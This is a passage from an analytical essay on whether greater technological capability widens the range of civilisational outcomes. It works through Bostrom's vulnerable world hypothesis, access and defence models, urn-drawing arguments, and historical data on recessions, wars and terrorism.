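| 10 | 0.99 | 1% | 9.8 | 3.96 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 9.98 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

If capability grows tenfold and *p* stays at 0.8, the variance grows a hundredfold, from 0.64 to 64. Relative spread does not change, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow tenfold. If capability grows tenfold and *p* rises to 0.999, the variance falls from 0.64 to 0.40, so outcomes are less spread out despite the greater capability.

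In general, when capability rises from *k*₀ to *k*₁ and the probability of a gain changes from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the variance falls only if:

*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] < (*k*₀/*k*₁)²

For a tenfold rise in capability, the right-hand side is 1/100. If *p* starts at 0.8, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, so the new value must be below 0.0016. This requires *p* to exceed about 0.9984, so the chance of a loss must fall from one in five to less than about one in 620. When losses are already rare, *p*(1 − *p*) is almost the same as 1 − *p*, so the range narrows only if the chance of a loss falls by a larger factor than the square of the rise in capability. If capability doubles, for example, that chance must fall to less than a quarter of its previous value.

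The variance would also fall if *p* dropped below about 0.0016, since almost certain ruin is as predictable as almost certain success.

This is a demanding version of the fourth premise. Choices and control can improve greatly without improving enough to stop outcomes from widening. With *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.99, for example, the variance is about six times its starting value, even though a loss is a twentieth as likely and the average shortfall has halved.

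Conversely, variance can fall while an irreversible outcome, such as extinction, becomes possible. With *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.999, both the variance and the average shortfall are lower than at the start, but the rare loss is ten times larger. If the society could recover from a loss of 1 but not from a loss of 10, its chance of an irreversible outcome has risen from zero to 0.1%.

The model assumes that people use every capability they obtain. Suppose the society with *k* = 10 and *p* = 0.999 has an even chance of leaving its new technology unused, for an outcome of 0. This halves its chance of a loss but raises its variance from 0.40 to about 25, because it is now uncertain whether the society will get the benefits. The model also makes the gain and the loss equal, unlike the case of nitrogen, and it excludes middling futures, which *Beyond Existential Risk* argues could be likely. It covers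 a single gamble by a single society, although many people take such gambles repeatedly and an irreversible loss would end the series.

The chance of success, *p*, probably also depends on capability, *k*. Better means of control could raise *p* as *k* grows. If Forethought is right that moral agreement weakens as people gain the power to pursue their separate ideals, *p* could fall instead.

A society may not be able to tell from experience whether greater capability is widening or narrowing its range of outcomes. Suppose it develops fifty powerful technologies without a disaster. If the technologies were independent, this would happen about 61% of the time with *p* = 0.99 and about 95% of the time with *p* = 0.999, so the record would be only weak evidence for the higher figure. Yet a tenfold rise in capability from the table's starting point widens outcomes at 0.99 and narrows them at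 0.999.

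## Dangerous inventions and the number of people who can use them

The danger from a technology depends on how many people can use it as well as on what it can do. A bomb that any student can build is much more likely to go off than an equally destructive bomb that only a superpower can build.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

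### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard might have tried to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the researchers it expelled would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. Scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, but they could never have found every broken window pane. In Bostrom's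 optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic one, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb.

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Treaties are part of the reason, but they could work only because bombs are hard to make, which nobody chose or knew in advance.

### What the hypothesis claims

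The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
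- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who causes the damage.

| Type | Example | Who causes the damage |
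|---|---|---|
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who thought the benefits outweighed the risks |
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few of the many people with access |
| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Powerful states with a strong incentive to strike |
| 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C | A great many people, each doing slight damage |

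Experts make serious errors about new technology, which makes Type 0 more plausible than it may sound. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

The hypothesis concerns only the lower tail of outcomes. It would be equally true whether every other invention was useless or brought enormous benefits. Bostrom separately believes that technology has been overwhelmingly good for people so far. On its own, the hypothesis describes the move from the "simple" society to the "simple but dangerous" one.

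The threshold for devastation is also much lower than for existential catastrophe. Bostrom sets it at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity. Even if the hypothesis is true, civilisation could avoid devastation by leaving the default condition, and Bostrom considers much stronger surveillance and global governance as ways to do this. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

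### Counting the people with access

A simple model of type 1 shows why access matters. Suppose *n* people are each able to cause a catastrophe, and each does so in a given year with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The chance that one person refrains is 1 − *p*, so the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The yearly risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If defences stop each attempt with probability *d*, only a fraction 1 − *d* of attempts succeed, and the yearly risk becomes:

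1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table takes *p* to be one in a million.

| People with access | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |

When the risk is small, it is roughly *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*). If access grows a hundredfold, the share of attempts that get past defences must fall to a hundredth of its previous level to keep the risk the same. Restricting access is not enough either. If two governments each had a 1% chance of starting a catastrophic war in a given year, the risk would be about 2%, twice the risk from 10,000 people who each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. This is Bostrom's type 2a, where *n* is small but strong incentives make *p* large.

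*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses almost the same model to estimate how long a civilisation remains able to communicate with other stars. If *E* people or groups can end the civilisation, and each has a probability *P* of doing so in any year, its chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*) to the power *E* × *y*. The median lifetime is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years.

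To estimate *E* roughly, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. The articles listed about 1.56 million different author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on at least five articles. Sotos suggests that a few innovations could soon give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, civilisation's median lifetime would be about 700 years, but the risk of its ending would reach 1% within ten years. If the number of people with access also grew by 2% a year, the median would fall to about 135 years.

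These figures illustrate how the risk would behave and are not a forecast. Publishing on genetics is very different from being able to make a weapon and spread it around the world, and Sotos acknowledges that far fewer people engineer organisms. The values of *P* are guesses, and Sotos assumes that the first use always ends civilisation.

An earlier model by Cooper, which Sotos describes, drops that last assumption. It starts with ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing an agent that kills about half the population. That implies about a thousand attacks in the first year, yet the population takes 8,000 years on average to go extinct, presumably because attacks also kill potential attackers. With 250,000 people left, there would be one attack every 40 years, which gives the survivors time to recover. Such a world would be devastated by Bostrom's standard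 almost at once, long before it died out.

### Independence and constant motives

People often act together or copy one another. If a million people belong to a thousand groups of a thousand, and the members of each group always make the same choice, there are in effect only a thousand decision-makers. With *p* at one in a million, the yearly chance of at least one attack then falls from 63% to 0.1%.

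That is reassuring if a single attack is enough for a catastrophe. But in the easy nukes case, devastating civilisation would probably take hundreds of attacks. With independent individuals, the average is one attack a year and the chance of a hundred is practically zero. With groups, there is a 0.1% chance of a thousand attacks at once. Copying can also raise *p* itself, since Bostrom expects the first nuclear attack by an individual to give many other people the idea.

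Sotos writes that letting *P* vary around its mean would make survival less likely. This is right if people differ from one another. In the extreme case, one person in a million is certain to attack and the rest never would, so the risk is 100% instead of 63%. But it is wrong if *p* is uncertain and the same for everyone. If *p* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the average is still one in a million, but the risk in the first year falls to 43%.

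The risk also depends on whether willingness to destroy civilisation is a lasting trait or something each person has a fresh chance of developing every year. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Suppose the figure is exactly one in a million and 180,000 people have access to the technology. If each person has that chance every year, the median time to catastrophe is just under four years. If willingness is a lasting trait, there is an 84% chance that none of the 180,000 has it, and then no catastrophe happens until someone new gains access or someone with access becomes willing.

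In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed membership and that totalitarianism creates many of its members. The effect is named after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. A novel is weak evidence about how often this happens, but if repression does produce people who want to destroy civilisation, harsh policing could raise *p* while it improves *d*.

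Reducing the number of such people may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving this "apocalyptic residual" would cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because the destructiveness of a black ball is uncertain by several powers of ten. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 powers of ten, which is 7.5% of a range spanning four powers of ten. In most scenarios, the halving would not change the outcome, because there were already too few such people to cause a catastrophe or there would still be far more than enough.

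Finally, *p* need not reflect malice. If many well-meaning people each decide independently whether to publish a dangerous design, somebody will probably misjudge the risk and publish it. Bostrom calls this the *unilateralist's curse*.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

The access model treats defence as fixed, but better technology usually helps both attackers and defenders. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and cyberattacks in which both sides increase their investments together. In both cases, more investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

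In the simpler model, which covers cyberattacks, a program has ten security flaws. Each side finds flaws at random, and the attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found and fixed it. If each side finds one, the attacker has on average 0.9 usable flaws, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the defender found the same one. If each finds five, on average half of the attacker's five remain usable, or 2.5. If each finds nine, the average falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero.

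An invasion works in much the same way. Small armies leave gaps in a long front, and an attacker can concentrate its forces there. Once both armies are large enough, the defender can cover the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe derive this pattern from four conditions, which together are sufficient:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
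- With less investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if it succeeds somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose the defender launches one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. On average, one missile gets through in an attack of ten and ten get through in an attack of a hundred, although the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. The defender cannot keep adding interceptors, because they would eventually get in one another's way.

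Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and terrorism to future work. Sotos expects defence to lag, for reasons that suggest pathogens could resemble missiles more than software. The influenza A virus has about 880 million variants that differ from it at just two points in its genome. Most would not need a separate defence, but developing defences one at a time for even a small fraction of them would be hopeless. Defenders would also have to detect an outbreak, identify the agent, and develop, test, manufacture and distribute a remedy before the disease spread too far. Far-UVC lamps, if they work as hoped, would make most of these steps unnecessary.

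Even if the balance eventually favours defenders, the world first has to get through the period when it favours attackers. An almost perfect defence may also not be enough when a single successful attack is catastrophic. In the access model, a defence that stops 99% of attempts still leaves a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe when a million people have access.

The risk over time depends heavily on how the defence fails. If there is one attempt a year and each independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds within a century is 63%. If there is instead a 99% chance that the defence stops every attempt and a 1% chance that it stops none, the risk over the century is only about 1%.

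### Inventions that neutralise earlier ones

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that the urn metaphor makes technology look more dangerous than it is, because one invention can neutralise another. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or engineered immune systems might defeat bioterrorism. Even easy nukes might become survivable if people lived far apart in blast-resistant buildings. The essay assumes that civilisation would be safe if people discovered every possible technology at once, including new ways of cooperating. If so, the danger comes only from discovering technologies in the wrong order.

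The essay concludes that it is better to draw many balls at once. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, someone who draws one at a time has a 50% chance of getting the black ball first, while someone who draws both together is safe.

This advantage shrinks quickly as the urn gets larger. With a hundred balls, of which one is black and one is its antidote, drawing ten at a time instead of one lowers the chance that the black ball comes out before its antidote only from 50% to about 45%. Adding more black balls also makes a safe order less likely. If there are ten, each with its own antidote, and people draw one ball at a time, the chance that every antidote comes out before its black ball is one in 1,024.

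An attacker may also need to succeed only once, in one place, whereas a vaccine has to reach most of the world. So even if a dangerous technology and the defense against it were discovered on the same day, the danger could last for years.

The deepest disagreement is over whether every danger has an antidote. The essay argues that this is almost certain, because technology is so powerful and black balls appear to be so rare. But having many beneficial inventions does not guarantee that one of them counters a particular threat. Bostrom agrees that a protective technology can close a vulnerability, but he thinks some vulnerabilities may never close, and suggests that nuclear weapons may be an example. The objection does show that the colour of a ball depends on the society that draws it, since a discovery that would destroy a poor and unprepared society might do little harm to one that already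 had the right defences.

### What past safe draws can show

In *Drawing blanks and winning*, Engler and Fischer (2024) start from Bostrom's urn and argue that, because of his hypothesis, we need to assess the global catastrophic risk from human ingenuity. The obvious evidence about how large that risk is comes from humanity having made a great many inventions and survived them all.

Such a record is only weak evidence of safety, as in the example of fifty technologies without a disaster. If 1.2% of the balls were black, a run of 250 safe draws would happen about 5% of the time, and the chance of drawing at least one black ball in the next hundred draws would be about 70%. The record is also consistent with an urn that contains no black balls.

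An online essay, *a toy model for technological existential risk*, tries to get a single figure from *Laplace's rule of succession*. The rule starts from the assumption that every possible proportion of black balls is equally likely. After *n* safe draws, it gives the chance of at least one black ball in the next *m* draws as:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The result depends heavily on what counts as a draw:

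| One draw is | Record starts | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 10,000 years ago | 1% |
| A year | 250 years ago | 28% |
| A year of one person's life | 1750 | 62% |
| $1 billion of economic output | 1750 | 90% |

The estimate rises down the table because each row places a larger share of all the draws in the next century. The coming century may produce several times as much economic output as the whole period since 1750, even though it is short compared with the ten thousand years of history before it.

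The starting assumption matters at least as much. Laplace's rule assumes that the urn contains some black balls, so it implies that people will eventually draw one if they continue for long enough. Suppose an observer instead starts with a 50% credence that the urn contains none and otherwise follows Laplace's rule. After the same 250 safe years, that credence rises to 99.6%, and the risk over the next hundred years is 0.1% instead of 28%.

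The record is also harder to interpret if a black ball means extinction, because every observer would then see a record with no black balls, however dangerous the urn was. People disagree about how much this weakens the evidence. The problem matters less for devastation as Bostrom defines it, since most people could survive the loss of 15% of the population and would remember it.

All these calculations treat inventions as blind draws from the same urn. Ćirković calls this a very crude picture, because engineers build technologies step by step from existing ones and can often work out in advance what is possible. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that would show where the dangerous ones lie. Bostrom similarly suggests that the balls might have different textures that give clues to their colour. An inventor would learn more from such clues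 than from the number of safe balls already drawn. For example, we can learn very little about the danger of engineered viruses from thousands of years of safe ploughs, looms and steam engines.

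## Ordinary setbacks and rare disasters in the historical record

Rich countries have fewer and milder recessions than poor ones. Broadberry and Wallis (2025), in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long-Run Economic Performance*, sorted 142 countries by income and counted the years from 1950 to 2011 in which income per person fell. It fell in almost 37% of years in the poorest countries, with incomes below $2,000 a year, and in 16% of years in the richest, with incomes above $20,000. In the years when income fell, the richest countries lost 2.3% on average, and every poorer group lost at least 4.2%.

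In relative terms, then, economic development seems to have gone together with less spread.

### Why bad years became rarer

Broadberry and Wallis split a country's long-run growth into two parts:

long-run growth = (share of growing years × average growth in them) − (share of shrinking years × average loss in them)

In the richest countries, years of growth added 3.19 percentage points to long-run annual growth, and years of shrinking subtracted 0.37. In the poorest, years of growth added 2.48 points and years of shrinking subtracted 1.63. Shrinking accounts for 64% of the difference in long-run growth between the two groups. In the years when poor countries grew, they grew slightly faster than rich ones.

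The economies of today's rich countries used to shrink much more often. Annual estimates for Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain go back to the thirteenth or fourteenth century, and for most of that time these economies shrank about as often as they grew. By the nineteenth century they shrank in about a third of years. Across 18 European and New World countries, the share of years in which economies shrank fell from about a third before 1950 to an eighth afterwards.

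The exception is the period from 1910 to 1950, which included two world wars and the Great Depression. Good years became better in almost all of these countries, but bad years worsened by about as much and became slightly more common. Their technology, some of the most advanced in the world at the time, did not protect them.

Broadberry and Wallis doubt that technology explains much of the long decline in economic shrinking. As bad years became rarer, growth in good years usually fell, whereas it would have risen if technical progress had simply raised growth in every year. In Britain, for example, growth in good years fell from 2.85% in the first half of the eighteenth century to 2.47% in the second half, while the average loss in bad years fell from 2.78% to 1.98%. The move away from farming, with its unreliable harvests, also explains little of the decline. Government policy does not explain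 much either, since British budgets in the 1950s and 1960s probably made fluctuations worse.

They conclude that the ultimate cause is stable political institutions. Since 1875, only 4% of governments in the 18 countries have ended irregularly, for example through a coup or an assassination, compared with 25% elsewhere. This is suggestive, but causation may also run the other way, since a recession can bring down a government. Among middle-income countries, political upheavals become rarer as income rises, but years of economic shrinking do not, which the theory does not easily explain.

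Technology might also steady an economy without raising its average growth. *Technological diversification* (Koren and Tenreyro, 2013) models firms that use many kinds of input, each subject to its own shocks. A firm with more inputs depends less on any one, so good luck with one can offset bad luck with another. It can also switch between them. A 2007 draft of the paper gives the example of a steelmaker that can process iron ore of many qualities and so suffers less when high-quality ore runs short. Firms adopt new inputs to increase their profits, and the extra stability is a by-product.

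The model can produce a fall in volatility about as large as the one in the data. It doesn't always produce a fall, because an economy could use more inputs and still come to rely heavily on one. Broadberry and Wallis left six oil and gas exporters, including Kuwait and Qatar, out of their richest group, so their figure of 16% may not apply to countries that became rich from a single resource.

Koren and Tenreyro's mechanism fits some of the evidence that Broadberry and Wallis use against technology. Suppose a country's annual growth follows a bell curve with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 5%. Its economy will shrink in 34% of years, by 3.3% on average, and grow by an average of 4.8% in the others. If the standard deviation halves, it will shrink in 21% of years, by 1.4% on average, and grow by an average of only 2.9% in the others. Bad years become rarer and milder, and good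 years become less good, as they did in the historical data.

But the country's average growth is still 2%, whereas average growth in the 18 countries rose from 1.40% a year in 1820–1870 to 2.55% in 1950–2008. So diversification could explain part of what happened, but something else must have raised the average.

### Shocks that hit everyone at once

Averaging works well only if the shocks are largely independent. *Correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 0 for independent quantities and 1 for quantities that always rise and fall in step.

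Take *n* equal units, such as farms, whose outputs each have a variance of σ², and suppose that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their total output is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the total by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², so:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The table gives the variance of the average as a percentage of one unit's variance.

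| Number of units | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 14.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 6% | 50.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% | 50% |

With 100 units, the variance of the average is 0.01σ² if the units are independent and 0.505σ² if ρ is 0.5. Adding units shrinks only the (1 − ρ)/*n* part of the formula. The rest comes from shocks that the units share, which don't average out.

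Correlation makes an even bigger difference to the worst case. Suppose each of a hundred towns has a 1% chance of losing its harvest in any year. If the towns are independent, the chance that they all lose it in the same year is one in 10²⁰⁰. Now suppose that all the towns have the same outcome in half of all years and are independent in the rest, which makes ρ equal to 0.5. The chance that they all lose their harvests is then 0.5% a year. An average of one town a year loses its harvest in both cases, but only in the second is there a real risk that no town has food to share.

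Electricity grids are a well-studied case of technology linking risks that were once separate. Early power stations served their own towns, so a breakdown in one did not affect the others. Engineers then connected the stations so that some could supply power when others failed, which made ordinary breakdowns less disruptive. But a connected grid can also spread a failure. On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down, while a software fault kept operators from noticing. The load shifted to other lines, which overloaded and shut down in turn. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

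Cirillo and Taleb (2015) argue in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* that a war in ancient Italy could affect Gaul but not Australia, whereas a war in the Middle East today could in principle become a world war. The shocks of 1910 to 1950 were also shared, so using a thousand kinds of input did not protect a country from a war that interrupted most of them at once.

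### Everyday violence and the worst centuries

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over long stretches of history. The book has many charts of falling homicide rates but no comparable series for deaths in wars and atrocities. Holden Karnofsky tried to fill this gap in *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, published on Cold Takes. He took Matthew White's list of the hundred deadliest wars and atrocities, spread each death toll evenly over the years the event lasted, and calculated a death rate for each century from the fifth century BC onwards. The table shows some of the results.

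| Century | Deaths per 100,000 people a year | Deadliest event and its share of the deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 8th | 37.6 | An Lushan rebellion in China (90%) |
| 11th | 3.5 | Middle Eastern slave trade (95%) |
| 13th | 98.0 | Conquests of Genghis Khan (90%) |
| 17th | 104.9 | Fall of the Ming dynasty (48%) |
| 18th | 33.3 | Famines in British India (34%) |
| 19th | 44.6 | Taiping rebellion in China (36%) |
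| 20th | 81.1 | Second World War (33%) |

The rates were mostly much lower before the thirteenth century, but they show no clear trend from then to the twentieth. The two world wars and the regimes of Stalin and Mao killed about 50 people per 100,000 a year, averaged over the twentieth century. That is as high as the worst national homicide rates today, and usually more than ten times the homicide rate in rich countries.

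Karnofsky suggests that stronger states reduced everyday violence but made rare, extreme violence worse, a claim he admits is "a bit on the provocative side". By his rough estimates, the two trends may have offset each other until the eighteenth century or later. Both kinds of violence have been low since the mid-twentieth century, but he does not find this very reassuring, because massive death tolls have sometimes followed centuries of relative peace.

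The early data are too weak to establish this pattern. Karnofsky found homicide rates only for a few European countries from the 1300s and for the United States from the 1600s. He assumed a rate of 100 per 100,000 a year for the whole world before the thirteenth century. If the true rate was much lower, there was less everyday violence to reduce, and the rise in extreme violence would outweigh the fall in everyday violence.

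Estimates for individual atrocities also differ widely. White attributes 40 million deaths to Genghis Khan, while another estimate is 11 to 15 million. Using the lower range would cut the thirteenth-century rate from 98 to about 34–43. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion run from 8 million to 36 million. The highest comes from a fall in the number of people the Chinese government counted, which may be partly because the government could no longer find all its taxpayers.

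Early historians surely missed many massacres. Karnofsky doubts that any of these rivaled the worst known ones, but many smaller massacres could still have killed a large number of people in total.

### Weapons, population and state power

Even if the worst disasters did become deadlier, better weapons may not be the reason. Genghis Khan's armies fought mainly with bows, yet by White's figures the thirteenth century had a higher death rate than the twentieth, which had machine guns and bombers.

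Population growth explains part of the rise in absolute death tolls. The Second World War killed about 73 million people on Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimate, more than any other conflict in their data, but that was about 3% of the world's population. The wars of China's Three Kingdoms, in the second and third centuries, killed about 19%, although over several decades.

State power can also increase the death toll without any advance in weapons. Stalin and Mao were able to cause millions of deaths through famine mainly because their governments controlled farmers and grain. Whether these famines support the argument that greater capability widens the range of outcomes depends partly on how technology is defined. Bostrom's definition is broad enough to count a state's ability to requisition a whole country's harvest as an advance in capability, but if technology means only machines, the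 famines are evidence that politics matters more.

Technology has also saved many lives in war. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel note in *After the Hemoclysm* that until the Second World War, disease killed far more American soldiers than the enemy did. Medicine and weapons improved over the same period as states and populations grew, so comparing centuries cannot isolate the effect of weapons.

### Heavy tails

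The sizes of wars have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge wars are rare but far more common than they would be under a bell curve. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with human height. If Americans' heights kept their current average but were distributed like war sizes, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people at random would measure many tiny people before finding a giant.

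The usual model of a heavy tail is a *power law*, in which the chance that an event is larger than *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ᵃ. A smaller *a* means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb studied 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Their estimate for the larger conflicts corresponds to an *a* of about 0.67, so conflicts that kill ten times as many people are about a fifth as common.

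When *a* is 1 or less, the average of a power law is infinite. However long the record, an event large enough to raise the average again will eventually occur. A war cannot kill more than the world's population, so the true average death toll is finite, but the average in the record may be far too low. After allowing for this upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb estimate that the true average for large conflicts is about twice the average in their data. When they randomly removed up to a tenth of the large conflicts, the tail stayed heavy in over 99% of trials, so missing records probably don't explain the heavy tail.

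Heavy tails make a few peaceful decades weak evidence that war is declining. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average. If such conflicts happen at random at a constant rate, 52% of the gaps between them will last at least sixty years. In 1858, decades before the world wars, the historian Henry Buckle declared that war was steadily declining and pointed to the nearly forty years of peace that had recently ended (quoted in *Forecasting*, 2020).

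The times between conflicts may also have a heavy tail. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* found that they followed a power law from 1816 to 2014. If so, very long gaps are more common than a constant rate of conflict would imply, and a long peace is even weaker evidence of change.

### Has war declined?

Cirillo and Taleb found no trend in the frequency of large conflicts over the past 500 years. Clauset reached a similar conclusion from 95 interstate wars that began from 1823 to 2003, counting a war as large if it caused more than 26,625 battle deaths. He did so even though large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years after that.

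To see whether this could be luck, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. He kept each war's date but drew its size at random from the sizes of all 95 wars. A period at least as long and as peaceful as the one since 1940 appeared in 62% of these histories. He estimates that the current pattern would have to continue for about a hundred years after 2003 before it became strong evidence that the underlying risk had fallen.

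Spagat and colleagues object that Clauset's data leave out too many early wars. For the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, the data include a war only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. This rule excludes civil wars, such as the American Civil War, and most wars of colonial conquest, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues instead used a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 that has no such requirement.

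On this list, an average of 1.34 wars began each year up to 1950, and 0.8 a year afterwards. If the rate had not changed, the probability of so few wars beginning after 1950 would be less than 1 in 10,000. For the larger half of the wars, those with more than 4,178 soldiers killed in action, the same probability is slightly above 3%.

The very largest wars show no decline in frequency after 1950. Ten wars that each killed more than 100,000 soldiers in action began in the 151 years up to 1950. At that rate, 4.04 would be expected in the following 61 years, and four began. But wars of this size are too rare for these counts to rule out a decline. Even for wars above the median size, Spagat and colleagues' test would miss a 30% drop in frequency more than half the time.

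A reply to Clauset from the University of Oslo uses his data and finds the clearest change in 1965, when the Vietnam War escalated. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, those after that date have a thinner tail. If 1965 had been chosen in advance, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.7% of the time. But 1965 was chosen because the difference was greatest there, so the 0.7% figure overstates the evidence. A test for a change at any date was not statistically significant.

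The evidence for a decline is stronger when researchers divide war deaths by world population. That ratio makes sense for estimating a random person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset objects that treating the ratio as a theory of what causes wars implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier.

Medicine raises a similar problem, because many soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, so an equally fierce war causes fewer deaths. Some critics think this makes the decline partly an illusion. Spagat and colleagues reply that saving lives is one way war has become less deadly. Both views are reasonable, but judging whether people have become more peaceful requires accounting for better medicine, as the critics do.

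Researchers agree more about wars between great powers. *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the debate, concludes that these wars have declined since 1945, but that war in general may not have. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* finds that these wars began to decline in Western Europe well before 1945, so nuclear weapons cannot be the only reason.

Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, including eight between states, both the highest numbers since its records began in 1946. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people that year, the second-highest toll of any year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. That is about 3 per 100,000 people worldwide, far below the twentieth-century average in Karnofsky's table, though the table also includes famines.

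Ordinary conventional wars probably became less common after 1950, at least until recently. We don't know whether the same is true of the wars that kill tens of millions, which account for most war deaths.

### Terrorism in richer and poorer countries

Terrorism data allow a more direct test of whether the worst events are more severe in advanced societies, because there are thousands of attacks to compare. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) covers 10,878 attacks from 1968 to June 2006 that killed or injured at least one person. It compares attacks in members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with attacks elsewhere.

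Their exponents equal *a* + 1, because they describe the chance of an event of a particular size rather than the chance of exceeding it. The table lists them beside Clauset's figure for wars. In each case, the power law applies only above a minimum size.

| Events | Exponent | How common events ten times as large are |
|---|---|---|
| Wars between states | 1.53 | 30% as common |
| Terrorism in OECD countries | 2.02 | 10% as common |
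| Terrorism elsewhere | 2.51 | 3% as common |

Only 11% of the attacks took place in OECD countries, but these had a heavier tail, meaning that a larger share were extreme. Karnofsky suggests a similar pattern for violence in general.

Industrialisation could cause this by giving attackers better weapons and more crowded targets. But Clauset and colleagues note that 89% of the most severe attacks in the OECD happened in eight of its thirty countries. Turkey, not one of the richer members, had the most attacks overall. If industrialisation were the main cause, severe attacks should be spread more evenly, so politics probably matters a great deal.

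Casualties also varied by type of weapon. Attacks with knives killed or injured 2.4 people on average, attacks with firearms 4.1 and attacks with explosives 18.9. Chemical and biological attacks averaged 274, but there were only 19 of them. The sarin attack on the Tokyo underground accounts for 5,012 of those casualties, and that figure is too high. The other 18 attacks averaged about 11. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these data about how bad a biological attack could be, although biological weapons are a main reason to worry about many people having powerful technology.

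Terrorism's tail also showed little sign of getting heavier over these four decades. Smaller attacks became more common, while the frequency of the most severe ones hardly changed.

### What history can show about extinction

Estimates of extinction risk made by extending one of these curves depend heavily on the shape of its tail. Clauset's model implies a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, 16.6 million, about once every 161 years. Extending his power law to 8 billion deaths gives a war that large about once every 4,200 years. With the same rate of wars as large as the Second World War, but the thinner tail estimated in the University of Oslo reply for wars since 1965, the interval is about 49,000 years.

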